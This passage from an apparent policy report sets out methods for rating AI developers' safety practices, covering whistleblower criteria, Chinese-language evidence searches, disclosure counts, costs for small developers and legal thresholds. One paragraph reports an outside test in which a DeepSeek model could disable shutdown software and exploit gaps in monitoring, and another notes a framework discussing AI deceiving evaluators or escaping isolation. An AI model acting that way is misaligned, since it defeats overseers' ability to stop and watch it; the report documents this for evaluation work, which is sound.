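| Company structure | Can someone with no financial stake stop a release on safety grounds, even if the chief executive objects? | A binding rule, and a record of its use or a realistic test |
| Policy transparency | Can staff and contractors learn how to report a danger without asking a manager? | A public policy, or a legal notice that all of them receive |
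| Policy quality | Can a report reach an outside body with the power to act, and can the person get their job back or compensation? | A law or contract, with cases in which the remedy worked |
| Track record | What happened to people who raised serious concerns? | Documented cases, or an independent anonymous survey of staff |

The first question doesn't favour any country's corporate forms. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could put safety above profit even if other shareholders objected, but nobody could make him. Meta would get no credit for this, just as a Chinese company would get none for a Communist Party organisation that couldn't stop a release. Mistral would get credit for French whistleblower law once a rater had confirmed that the company's staff can use it.

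Critics can object that these questions could lead a rater to give very different legal systems the same mark, since French and Chinese law both forbid some kinds of retaliation. In practice, an employee in Paris can get help from an independent public authority, talk to a journalist under certain conditions and sue in a court that no ruling party controls. An employee in Hangzhou may have a valid labour claim and still decide that reporting is too dangerous.

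Marking law, policy and practice separately, and limiting the marks a company can get from legal texts alone, would reduce this problem. Raters could also ask employment lawyers in California, France and China to advise on the same imaginary case, in which a contractor finds that a model gives useful help with a dangerous virus, the company ignores her, and she tells a regulator and loses her contract. The lawyers would say which law protects her, how long a claim would take, what she could recover and whether they know of anyone who has won a similar claim.

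Raters may often have to leave Chinese developers' whistleblowing practice marked "unknown", because there is less evidence where staff are less free to speak. Rewording the criteria won't fix this, but raters can publish the "unknown" marks separately so that readers don't mistake them for a clean record or a proven failure.

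## Finding evidence on developers that publish little in English

When a rater looks for a company's incident-reporting policy and finds nothing, the company usually gets a zero. That is reasonable if the company has no policy or keeps it secret. But if the policy is on a Chinese-language page that the rater never opened, the zero is the result of an incomplete search. A reader of the scores cannot tell these cases apart.

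Suppose raters look for 100 documents from Chinese developers, and 40 of them exist. An English-only search that finds 30% of the existing documents turns up 12 and leaves 88 blanks, 28 of which are wrong because the documents exist. A Chinese-language search that finds 80% turns up 32 and leaves 68 blanks, 8 of them wrong. If 40 of the same 100 documents also exist for American developers, and an English search finds 95% of those, only 2 of the 62 blanks are wrong. Raters who search only in English and give a zero for every blank would then make 14 times as many mistakes about the Chinese developers, without meaning to treat anyone differently.

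Chinese industry insiders quoted in The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026) said that their companies reduce AI risks in their own way and that nobody should judge them through a Western lens. Raters can test part of this claim by searching in Chinese. If the companies document their safety work in Chinese, a rater who reads Chinese should find noticeably more of it than one who doesn't.

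### The SemiAnalysis count

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published a count of safety disclosures by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. It reviewed 857 models the companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. In *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the China Economic Review summarises the main figures from a Reuters story. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), from the Russian news site SecurityLab, adds when the late results appeared.

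| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of all 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Of these, published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The late results took a median of 42 days to appear, and the slowest took 349. The figures don't include a date for six of the 31 results. Another 13 releases belong to neither the 31 nor the 813, and may have come with general remarks about safety testing but no results.

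According to ПРАЙМ's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian report on the same story, SemiAnalysis counted a disclosure only if it gave specific results for a named model. The results could concern harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. This definition covers a broad range of subjects, so a toxicity test counts as much as a bioweapons test, but it excludes a company's statement that it tests all its models.

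The nine documents available at launch were mostly narrow. SecurityLab reports that four of them described how the model behaves when someone tries to misuse it, and that only three covered its abilities in cyberattacks or biology. The document on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of dangerous capabilities. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together.

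China Economic Review, SecurityLab and ПРАЙМ do not report which languages SemiAnalysis searched in, but most releases would still have no public result even if it had missed many published results. If SemiAnalysis found only half of them, the true number would be 62, or 7% of releases. If it found only a fifth, the number would be 155, or 18%.

The same accounts do not include a ranking of the nine companies. Search errors would matter far more in a ranking, because the 31 results average three or four per company and one overlooked report could change the order.

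They also don't explain what SemiAnalysis counted as a separate release. The average is about 95 releases per company, so many must be minor variants or specialised models. If a company publishes a model in eight sizes and tests only the largest, it scores 12.5% on a count of releases, even though it tested the version most likely to be dangerous. Models from 2021 and 2022 also lower the share, because detailed safety reports were rare everywhere then. Counting only each company's best model each year would be more useful to a safety rater.

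It is also hard to say how unusual the Chinese figure is. ПРАЙМ contrasts the Chinese companies with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which do publish tests of dangerous capabilities, but none of the three accounts counts American releases under the same rules. A fair count would have to include the small and specialised American models that get little attention. The FMTI offers only a rough comparison, since it counts companies instead of releases. Nine of its 13 companies are American and only four of the 13 reported risk tests at release, so at least five American companies did not. The strongest three American companies still publish far more than any Chinese rival.

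Companies may also have run tests without publishing them, as China Economic Review points out. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* mentions an anonymous source who claims that DeepSeek tests its models for dangerous capabilities before release and doesn't tell outsiders, but puts the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests of this kind at less than one in five. An anonymous claim shouldn't earn DeepSeek any points, but it is worth asking the company about.

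### Where to look

A rater has at least seven kinds of source to check for a Chinese developer, and most can establish only part of what a rubric requires.

| Source | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical reports | How the developer trained and tested a model | Safety may get only a few paragraphs |
| Model pages | Test scores, licence and warnings for one version | Companies can edit them without notice |
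| Regulatory filings | That a service went through registration | The assessment behind the filing is private |
| Standards-committee papers | Which companies helped to write a rule | Helping to write a rule is not the same as following it |
| Chinese-language policies | Rules on privacy, complaints and staff conduct | Companies scatter them across websites, apps and WeChat accounts |
| Stock-exchange prospectuses | Ownership, spending and legal disputes | Companies write them for investors |
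| Interviews | Reasons and informal practices | Speakers may flatter their employers or insist on anonymity |

Technical reports are the easiest place to start because Chinese developers usually publish them in English. They can contain more than a rater expects. For example, the Future of Life Institute credited Alibaba Cloud with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions.

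Regulatory filings show that Chinese developers produce many safety documents that the public doesn't see. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* counts more than 6,000 filings, including 67 products and algorithms registered by Alibaba and three by DeepSeek. To register, a company must write a safety assessment report of over 100 pages and keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. ChinaTalk also cites a Wall Street Journal report that companies test their models with 20,000 to 70,000 questions.

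A filing therefore shows that a company has done substantial testing, but the keywords and questions mostly concern content security, so it is weak evidence about risks from weapons or loss of control. The number of filings is also a poor measure of effort, since Alibaba has far more products to register than DeepSeek.

Standards papers are useful mainly as background. CSET's translation of the national standard on generative AI lists Baidu, Huawei's cloud business, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud among the standard's drafters, so none of the four can claim not to know its rules. In September 2026 the committee behind the standard published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. SecurityLab reports that the new version discusses AI systems that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape from isolated environments, but sets no binding thresholds for the most powerful models. A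 rater can use the framework to judge which risks Chinese developers have been officially warned about.

Prospectuses are useful evidence because companies and their directors can face legal claims over false statements in them. Z.ai and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and the exchange requires prospectuses in English as well as Chinese, so a rater has little reason to ignore them. A prospectus can show who controls a company and what it spends on research, but a long list of business risks is little evidence of what the company's engineers do to reduce them.

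Interviews can explain missing evidence when documents do not. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), which draws on conversations around the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with regulations. If that is right, a Chinese-language search may find little on dangers that the regulations leave out because the laboratories have done little testing on them.

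Outside tests help when a developer publishes nothing. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes an assessment by a Chinese AI-safety group. The group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions, but could still disable software meant to shut it down, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. A rater can use these results to score criteria on model behaviour, but not criteria on DeepSeek's own testing, because another group ran the tests.

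### How the FMTI and FLI gather evidence

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has gathered evidence in three ways. In 2023 it collected public information on ten companies, scored them and sent them the scores to dispute. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports, which could include information that was not yet public. In 2025 it asked for reports again, but wrote its own for companies that didn't supply one, including Alibaba and DeepSeek.

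After the change in 2024, companies disclosed information that the first search could not have found, on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, according to Wan and colleagues. This information accounted for about half of the points that AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer each received. These companies publish in English, so language was not the obstacle. Companies that did not agree to take part may have less to disclose, but a gap this large is a good reason to ask a developer before treating missing information as a fact about its conduct.

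For the 2025 edition, the researchers used AI agents to help find information on companies' practices. Wan and colleagues report that the agents meaningfully improved the search but could not replace people, and that the team reviewed every item the agents retrieved. This review protects against documents that an agent misread or invented, but not against missing documents that the agents never found, which are the bigger concern when rating Alibaba and DeepSeek.

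A company can do well without writing its own report if it publishes enough elsewhere. The team also compiled the evidence on Anthropic, which disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI did and more. OpenAI did better on only two indicators. But Anthropic publishes long documents in English, so its result doesn't show how well the same method works for a Chinese company.

FLI supplements its desk research with a survey, which it emailed to companies on 20 April 2026, about six weeks before it stopped collecting evidence. Four of the five American-owned companies answered, but Z.ai was the only one of the three Chinese companies to do so. The survey asks about things that companies seldom publish, such as how they control their own use of unreleased models, so FLI had less evidence about Alibaba and DeepSeek on the topics that public documents covered least.

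Taking part in the survey is also one of FLI's 37 indicators. A company that ignores it can lose credit for not answering, and lose more wherever its answers would have filled a gap in the evidence. Alibaba does not seem to have lost much credit for the missing response itself, since it got a D for information sharing, the same grade as Z.ai.

The Future of Life Institute says that it applied consistent search protocols and evidence standards to every company, but its account of the method does not mention languages. Searching for "whistleblower policy" on nine company websites is consistent but will miss a policy written in Chinese. Raters should have an equal chance of finding each company's existing documents, which may require more hours and different search terms for some companies.

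### What Chinese-language research adds

Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that wrote a release guide with Z.ai, follows Chinese policy and research closely. Its *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covers corporate safety commitments, plans to include frontier risks in technical standards, and new research papers. An outsider who checked only the developers' English websites would probably miss much of this.

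Evidence found in other languages can affect a rating only if the rubric has a place for it. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety pledges organised by a domestic industry alliance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a commentary on Chinese firms' promises the following month, so the information soon reached English readers. But FLI's five indicators on voluntary cooperation cover the G7's reporting scheme, the EU code, the Seoul commitments, FLI's own survey and a statement on superintelligence. The Chinese pledge has no indicator of its own, so a rater who found and translated it would have nowhere to record it.

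Finding a company's signature on a commitment would justify few points, because it only shows what the company has promised. It makes sense to check the promise against later releases, as SaferAI and others do for the companies that signed at Seoul.

Concordia AI's research counts need similar care. It found 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Two single months are a shaky basis for a trend. The figures weaken any claim that China ignores these risks, but most of the research groups are at universities, so we can learn little from them about DeepSeek or Alibaba. Chinese scientists also publish much of their technical work in English. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's detailed safety framework, which it wrote with Concordia AI, should likewise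 be credited to that laboratory and not to the companies FLI rates.

For example, a search limited to a company's English pages and technical reports could easily miss its participation in the testing scheme run by CAICT, a government-affiliated research institute. ChinAI reports that in 2026 CAICT invited Chinese companies to register their models for safety assessments in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. A company that registered a model early enough might deserve some credit under FLI's indicator for independent external testing before release.

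The rater would still have to find out which companies registered, whether the tests came before release and how independent CAICT is of the government and the companies. FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the results would have come too late for its July edition even if they had been published in English.

Raters can draw on other people's work, such as ChinAI's translation of the institute's work. The China AI Bulletin also monitors government filings, standards and laboratory releases in Chinese. Such newsletters let a rater learn that a document exists with little effort, but their editors choose what interests their readers and may never cover something as routine as a StepFun complaints policy.

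### A workable search protocol

A small team could follow these steps for an index of about nine companies:

1. **Decide what counts before searching.** The rater writes down the evidence that would satisfy each criterion, then has a native speaker choose the search terms. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a search for it also brings up data breaches and censorship. Names vary too. Z.ai has also traded as Zhipu, and Alibaba has marketed its Qwen models under the name Tongyi Qianwen.
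2. **Search in each developer's working languages.** For Chinese companies this means the seven kinds of source above, including WeChat accounts that Western search engines cover badly. For Mistral it means French as well as English.
3. **Keep a log and publish it.** Each entry gives the date, the place, the exact words, the language and the result, with a saved copy of anything relevant. A reader who knows of a missing document can then see why the rater missed it.
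4. **Test the search.** The rater picks 20 documents that certainly exist and checks how many the searchers, or their AI agents, can find without help.
5. **Ask the developer.** The rater sends its draft findings in Chinese, allows at least six weeks and accepts corrections that come with evidence. It publishes the corrections it rejects, with reasons, so that a company cannot quietly talk its score up.
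6. **Mark each blank according to what the rater knows.** "Not found" and "confirmed absent" need separate marks.

Two people searching independently can also estimate how much both of them missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. If one searcher finds *A* documents, the other finds *B*, and *C* documents appear on both lists, the estimated total is

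*A × B / C*

If the searchers find 12 and 10 documents, with 8 in common, the estimated total is 15. Together they have found 14, so they have probably missed about one. If they had only 4 in common, the estimated total would be 30, and they would have found 18. The method assumes that the searchers work separately and that all documents are about equally easy to find. If both overlook the same obscure websites, the estimate is too low.

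The marks could work like this:

| Mark | When to use it | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Found | A public document shows the practice | Normal credit |
| Confirmed but private | The rater has seen reliable evidence that is not public | Credit for the practice, none for disclosure |
| Not found | A logged search and a question to the developer produced no answer | No points, but the rater also reports what full credit would add |
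| Confirmed absent | The developer or another reliable source says that the practice does not exist | No points |

Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria. After an English-only search, a Chinese developer has 6 marked "found", 4 "confirmed absent" and 10 "not found". Its score is 30%, but it could be 80% if all 10 of the "not found" practices exist. An American developer has 12 found, 6 absent and 2 not found, which gives a range of 60% to 70%. Because the two ranges overlap, the rater cannot yet say which developer does more.

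A Chinese-language search and a reply from the developer then settle seven of the ten blanks, showing that two of the practices exist and five don't. The Chinese developer's range narrows to 40–55%, below the American developer's. Its score has risen by ten points, but the rater now has much better grounds for ranking it lower, so careful searching can confirm a low ranking as well as correct one.

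Using the lower figure as the main score keeps developers from gaining by staying silent, since a company can raise its score only by showing evidence of a practice. Readers can compare the lower figure with the upper one to see how much the rater doesn't know.

### Errors that would remain

Raters still depend on companies to tell the truth. FLI acknowledges that it cannot independently verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Survey replies in Chinese are no easier to check than replies in English, and companies may exaggerate in either language. Raters can check some claims by testing downloadable models, but not claims about how a company runs its meetings or controls its internal systems.

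Some companies may not be free to answer a rater's questions. A Chinese developer might worry about the legal risk of sending test results on a powerful model to a foreign non-profit, particularly one that campaigns on AI policy. Asking through a Chinese university or safety organisation could help, although the intermediary may want to stay on good terms with the developer. The same legal fears limit what employees can report, so a rater cannot count on whistleblowers for the missing evidence.

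Searching in Chinese can also lead raters to score a developer too highly. A rater who finds a 100-page "safety assessment" may give credit on a criterion about severe risks, even though the document is about banned words. Someone who knows both Chinese and the technology has to read the document, and two such readers will sometimes disagree about whether it meets a criterion written with American documents in mind.

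Raters who know the developer's language can still miss results that are published late. Of the 16 late results in SemiAnalysis's count that have dates, half appeared 42 days or more after launch. A rater who stops collecting evidence a week after launch would miss nearly all 16, and even one who waits six weeks would miss about half. Raters should therefore date each blank entry and search again before reusing it in the next edition.

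## Small developers: expectations set by resources or by risk

A small developer may have done less safety work because the work costs money, and even a thorough search can't find work that wasn't done. People who want raters to allow for this often say that expectations should be proportionate, which may mean proportionate to a company's resources or to the danger of its models. These two standards treat a small company with a powerful model very differently.

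### Two kinds of proportionality

Under means-based proportionality, a rater expects less of a developer that can afford less, so a start-up would not need a security team like Google's. Under risk-based proportionality, a rater expects less of a developer whose models can do less harm, however rich the developer is.

The two principles usually lead to the same expectations, because powerful models are expensive to build. They conflict when a large company makes a modest model or a smaller company makes a very capable one.

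| Case | Example | Expectation based on means | Expectation based on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, modest model | IBM's Granite 3 8B | High | Low |
| Smaller company, highly capable model | Mistral Large 4 | Lower | High |

Mistral is small only compared with its main competitors. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Kobie (2026) notes in *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round* that the company still trails its American rivals.

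A month later, Mistral launched a preview of Large 4, trained on 3,800 Nvidia chips. It says the model is among the top five in the world on Artificial Analysis's index of cyber ability. On a test of reproducing a real software flaw and then patching it, Large 4 scored 82%, more than any other model. Part of that lead comes from rivals refusing the task, which leaves Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra with scores near zero. The result is therefore weak evidence that Large 4 is the most skilled model, but a safety rater should still worry about it, because anyone can now download a model that doesn't refuse this work. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis's own tests support Mistral's cyber claims.

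A developer's resources matter when judging how much blame it deserves, but much less when judging whether its model is safe enough to release. Blaming a company for not doing what it can't afford seems unfair, and strict demands could leave AI development to a few very large companies. However, a developer's small budget doesn't reduce the harm to the victim of a cyberattack carried out with its model, and a developer that can't afford to make a model safe can delay its release or offer it to fewer people.

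### What safety work costs

Lack of money plausibly excuses missing some criteria but not others. Few cost figures are published, so the grouping below is based partly on how much labour each criterion takes to meet.

| Cost | Criterion | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A published safety framework | Staff time to write it, though keeping its promises can cost far more |
| Low | A reporting channel for staff and outsiders | A policy, an address and someone to answer |
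| Moderate | Standard tests of dangerous abilities | Computing time, engineers and some expert advice |
| High | Human uplift trials | Dozens or hundreds of participants, with supervision |
| High | Round-the-clock monitoring of a hosted service | At least five people to keep one on duty |
| High | Protecting weights from well-funded thieves | Specialist staff and secure hardware |

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) records that Anthropic used nine biology experts and two chemistry experts to probe Claude Opus 4.7 for help with known weapons. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with 19 PhD scientists on one set of laboratory questions and with 12 on another. A smaller developer that could use the same questions would not have to recruit its own scientists, so its tests could cost much less than the original ones.

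A human uplift trial is harder to do cheaply. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the success rates without and with the model. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the model raises success from 10% to 25%, a trial needs about 97 people per group. If it raises success only to 15%, the trial needs about 680. At a hypothetical $1,000 per person, two groups would cost about $190,000 in the easier case and $1.4 million in the harder one.

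Wan and colleagues report that IBM spent about $10 million in total on Granite 3 8B, and that Writer, an American start-up, spent $7–8 million on its model. The larger trial would add about 14% to IBM's costs, for a model that probably doesn't need such a trial. For a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model, the same trial would add less than 1%.

Even so, FLI found that none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model FLI assessed, though Google DeepMind did cite preliminary results from a trial by an outside laboratory, Panoplia. Money can't be the main reason the richest companies skip these trials. FLI couldn't compare spending on weight security because companies rarely disclose it.

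Monitoring costs are easier to estimate. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and at least five once they take holidays. At $150,000 each, five people cost $750,000 a year, about a tenth of what Writer spent on its model. A developer that only publishes weights avoids this cost, but people can still misuse its model.

### Whether small companies score lower

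Some small companies score well, which suggests that size doesn't largely determine scores. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), Writer scored 72 and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs scored 66. They and IBM made up the top group, which averaged 78 points, while the seven companies in the middle, including Google and OpenAI, averaged 36. Because IBM is a very large company, the top group's average doesn't show that small companies do better than large ones.

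The scores from Wan and colleagues are poor evidence that size matters, because the gap between established technology companies and start-ups depends on one or two companies. They report averages of 46.4 for established companies and 35.6 for start-ups. They list xAI as an established company, but the final scores produce an average of 46.4 only if xAI is left out. With xAI included, the established companies average 41.0 and the start-ups 40.4. Removing IBM from that established group lowers its average to 30.2.

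The top three share other advantages. They sell mainly to businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do, and they wrote their own transparency reports. Writing a report takes staff time, and companies had four weeks, or up to six on request. They could then respond to their draft scores, and AI21 gained 19 points at that stage, the most of any company, so a small team can do well if it makes the effort.

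Some companies may lack the staff to take part. One that declined told the researchers that its team was too busy. But Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, which have plenty of staff, also declined.

SaferAI scored only safety frameworks, partly to avoid favouring larger companies that publish more. Stelling and colleagues also preferred frameworks because they are lasting commitments, while a research paper may describe something a company did once. The reports that accompany models are also hard to score consistently because they vary in detail, even within one company.

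The smaller companies still did badly. Cohere scored 8% and Magic, an American coding start-up, scored 11%. But Naver, a large South Korean internet company, scored only 10%, and Microsoft and Amazon each scored only 18%, the median. On the criterion for a senior risk officer, Cohere scored 25%, the same as Microsoft and above the median of zero.

G42 scored 24%, above Google DeepMind's 20%, after SaferAI helped write its framework. This expert help may have made up for a shortage of experienced staff, in which case it would be worth offering to Cohere and Magic. It may also have taught G42 what SaferAI's scorers look for. A rater could test these explanations by having people with no connection to SaferAI score the framework under a different rubric.

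Scores in both studies vary too much among companies of similar size for size to be the main explanation. Size may still matter on particular criteria, but a total score can hide that effect by combining cheap criteria, such as having a policy, with expensive ones, such as running a trial. Raters should therefore compare small and large companies on cheap and expensive criteria separately.

### Mistral's F: means or priorities

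Mistral came last in FLI's index with a score of 0.33. It had far less money than the leading American companies, and FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, three months before Mistral's €3 billion funding round. But Mistral had already raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, which is plenty to pay for a safety framework and a published whistleblower policy.

Mistral promised a framework at the Seoul summit in 2024. Stelling and colleagues list it among six signatories that had not published one, along with Z.ai and MiniMax. Magic published one despite having far fewer resources than Mistral. FLI's reviewers described Mistral as the company most dismissive of severe AI risk, and it didn't answer FLI's survey. These facts suggest that Mistral's grade reflects its priorities more than its resources.

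Mistral's score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell by 37 points to 18 between the 2024 and 2025 editions, while the average fell by 17, even though Mistral's resources had grown. The comparison isn't exact, because the indicators had changed and Mistral didn't write its own report in 2025. Mistral earned none of the 34 points for disclosing the data, computing and other resources used to build its model, but it got 80% on safeguards for the people and companies that use the model. It seems to disclose more where customers have a direct interest.

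Mistral's FLI grade would have stayed low even if the company had met the criteria that require few resources. Publishing a framework that earned Meta's C- would have raised its score by at most 0.28, to about 0.61, which is still an F. Matching Meta's D+ in governance as well would have added at most another 0.22, bringing the score to about 0.83, a D-. A higher grade would have required testing, and FLI found no published dangerous-capability tests for Mistral Large 3.

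Before releasing the weights of Large 4, Mistral went further by having cybersecurity companies, selected partners and state authorities attack the model in realistic settings. The company can evidently organise outside testing, and a rater should give it credit for this in the next edition if it publishes the results. The details it promised to release with the weights covered architecture, benchmarks and training methods.

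Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that three more weeks of training before the release on 29 October raised the model's cyber-defence scores. A rater should therefore check whether the testers examined the final version or only the weaker preview.

### Where lawmakers drew the line

California's SB 53 bases developers' legal duties on both risk and resources. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

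| Law | Measure of risk | Measure of size | Treatment of smaller developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Revenue above $500 million | Basic disclosures and incident reports, but no required safety framework |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Revenue above $500 million | No required safety framework |
| AI Act (EU) | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the European Commission | None for the severe-risk duties | The same duties, with simpler ways to comply |

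The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Later amendments replaced this threshold with the revenue test. Spending on computing power is closer to a measure of risk because it roughly tracks a model's ability, while revenue mainly shows whether a company can pay for compliance.

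Revenue is also an imperfect measure of a developer's resources. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has few sales can afford an expensive trial, yet it counts as small under a revenue test. The EU defines small and medium-sized companies as those with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or assets of up to €43 million. A billion-euro funding round would usually push a company over the asset limit, but the company could still qualify on turnover.

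The computing thresholds can miss capable models. Suppose each of Mistral's 3,800 chips performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for such hardware. Together they would pass the EU's threshold after about 30 days and the American one after about ten months. Mistral Large 4 could therefore be among the best models at cyberattacks and still fall outside both state laws, whatever Mistral's revenue. A rater can avoid missing such models by testing them directly.

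Lawmakers have good reasons to base thresholds on revenue and computing use. A company can work out both before release, while capability tests leave more room for dispute. Revenue limits also spare small companies legal costs. But falling below a threshold only exempts a company from a legal duty, so a rater shouldn't treat it as evidence that the company's models are safe.

### Relying on tests of stronger models

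Smaller developers have another argument for doing fewer tests. If a company is several months behind the leaders, others have already tested and released stronger models, so the company's weaker model should be no more dangerous. Repeating the tests would waste money, and defenders have had time to prepare.

The argument is sound if three conditions hold. The tested model must be at least as capable as the follower's model in the relevant area of danger. The testers must have measured it without safeguards, or with safeguards that the follower's model also has. And they must have found that it was not dangerous. For example, if testers found that a stronger model couldn't help anyone make a virus even with its refusals removed, a weaker model trained on similar data probably can't either.

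The condition about capability fails when a model is behind overall but ahead in one area. LeMagIT describes strong cyber results for Large 4 but weaknesses in its programming. Someone who judged it by its coding scores could wrongly conclude that tests of better coding models had covered its cyber risks.

The other two conditions fail for several leading models. FLI's evidence sheets record these results for flagship models from the first half of 2026:

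| Model | Biological and chemical risk | Cyber risk |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Needs strong safeguards, though below the level for novel weapons | About the same as the previous version |
| GPT-5.5 | High, below critical | High, below critical |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below the alert threshold | Reached the alert threshold, below the critical level |
| Muse Spark | High without safeguards, moderate or lower with them | Moderate |

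Meta judged Muse Spark acceptable because of the safeguards it had added. That conclusion doesn't apply to a developer that later publishes the weights of an equally capable model, since users can remove the safeguards. Meta's test is a warning for such a developer. The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro on biological risk is more reassuring, but only for models that are no better at biology than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

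If open-weight models remain about half a year behind, followers in late 2026 are reaching roughly the level at which the leaders decided their own models needed safeguards. The argument was stronger when even the leading models were harmless on these tests.

A follower also learns little from tests of a rival's model about behaviour such as cheating, which depends on how each developer trains its models. It therefore has to run its own behavioural tests, most of which are moderately priced.

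The EU's code of practice allows a limited form of the follower argument. A developer can do less testing if its model scores no higher than a fully assessed reference model on relevant benchmarks and has no known differences that would increase the risk. The developer also needs enough information about the reference model's design and safeguards. A company can easily meet this last condition with its own earlier model, but rarely with a competitor's closed one.

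A rater could apply a similar rule. The follower would run inexpensive screening tests for each danger, with its model's safeguards removed, and publish how the model compares with those already assessed. For any danger where its model scored clearly below one that outsiders had found harmless, the follower could skip the expensive tests and still get full credit. Where its model came close to or passed one that needed safeguards, the follower would have to test further. Marginal risk, meaning how much danger the release adds to what is already available, is a separate question.

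### Grading risk and effort separately

A rater can allow for a developer's limited resources without lowering the safety standard by setting each model's tier according to its measured abilities. A model that scores low on screening tests would need to meet only the cheap criteria. One with moderate abilities would also need standard evaluations and some outside testing. A model like Large 4 would face the expensive criteria in cyber even if its developer had only twenty employees, but might face lighter ones in biology if it was weak there. A small company could also get more time to answer questions or submit a shorter report, since neither makes its model more dangerous.

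Shared evaluators could make the expensive tier more affordable. Suppose five developers each need an uplift trial with 100 people using the model and 100 working without it. Separate trials would need 1,000 people, while one joint trial with a single comparison group would need 600, provided that the task, the participants and the other available tools were the same. Government institutes could run such trials, or developers could pay into a fund according to their revenue. A fund would also address FLI's concern that evaluators who take money directly from a developer are less independent.

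Some small developers would still be unable to afford everything their models need. A rater can describe their position with two scores:

*risk control = controls in place / controls the model needs*

*effort = controls in place / needed controls the developer can afford*

| Developer | Needed | Affordable | In place | Risk control | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, capable model | 10 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 80% |
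| Small, capable model, careful | 10 | 6 | 6 | 60% | 100% |
| Small, capable model, careless | 10 | 6 | 1 | 10% | 17% |
| Small, modest model, careful | 4 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 100% |

A rater should report the two scores side by side rather than average them. Averaging would give 80% to both the large developer and the careful small one with a capable model, although the small one's model lacks twice as many controls. Buyers and regulators would mostly need the risk-control score, while a foundation deciding which developer to help might look for a high effort score and a low risk-control score.

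The effort score is easier to manipulate, because companies have a reason to understate their resources. A rater could publish a price range for each control and compare it with the company's funding, computing budget and number of staff. If a private company won't share enough information to show that its resources are limited, the rater can leave the effort score blank and still publish the score for risk control.

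## Which developers a safety index should include

A developer left out of every safety index can't get a bad grade, however little it does about safety. Leaving it out also changes how the other companies look, because the average, the ranking and any comparison between countries depend on which companies are included.

### How three raters chose their companies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) looks for companies that have released the most capable models, or that once did and still invest in new ones. For its latest index, it relied partly on the 11 April 2026 ranking from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. FLI also requires at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

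DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on the selection date, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept it for one more edition because of DeepSeek's sustained investment in advanced research. DeepSeek released its V4 model too late to affect the selection. Mistral is the only newcomer, since FLI had already rated the other eight companies in December 2025. FLI doesn't explain which rule brought Mistral in, but it was probably the European requirement, since the other eight are all American-owned or Chinese.

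For SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored only companies that had kept their Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. This excluded six companies that made the promise but did not publish a framework: Mistral, Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. It also excluded Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never made the promise.

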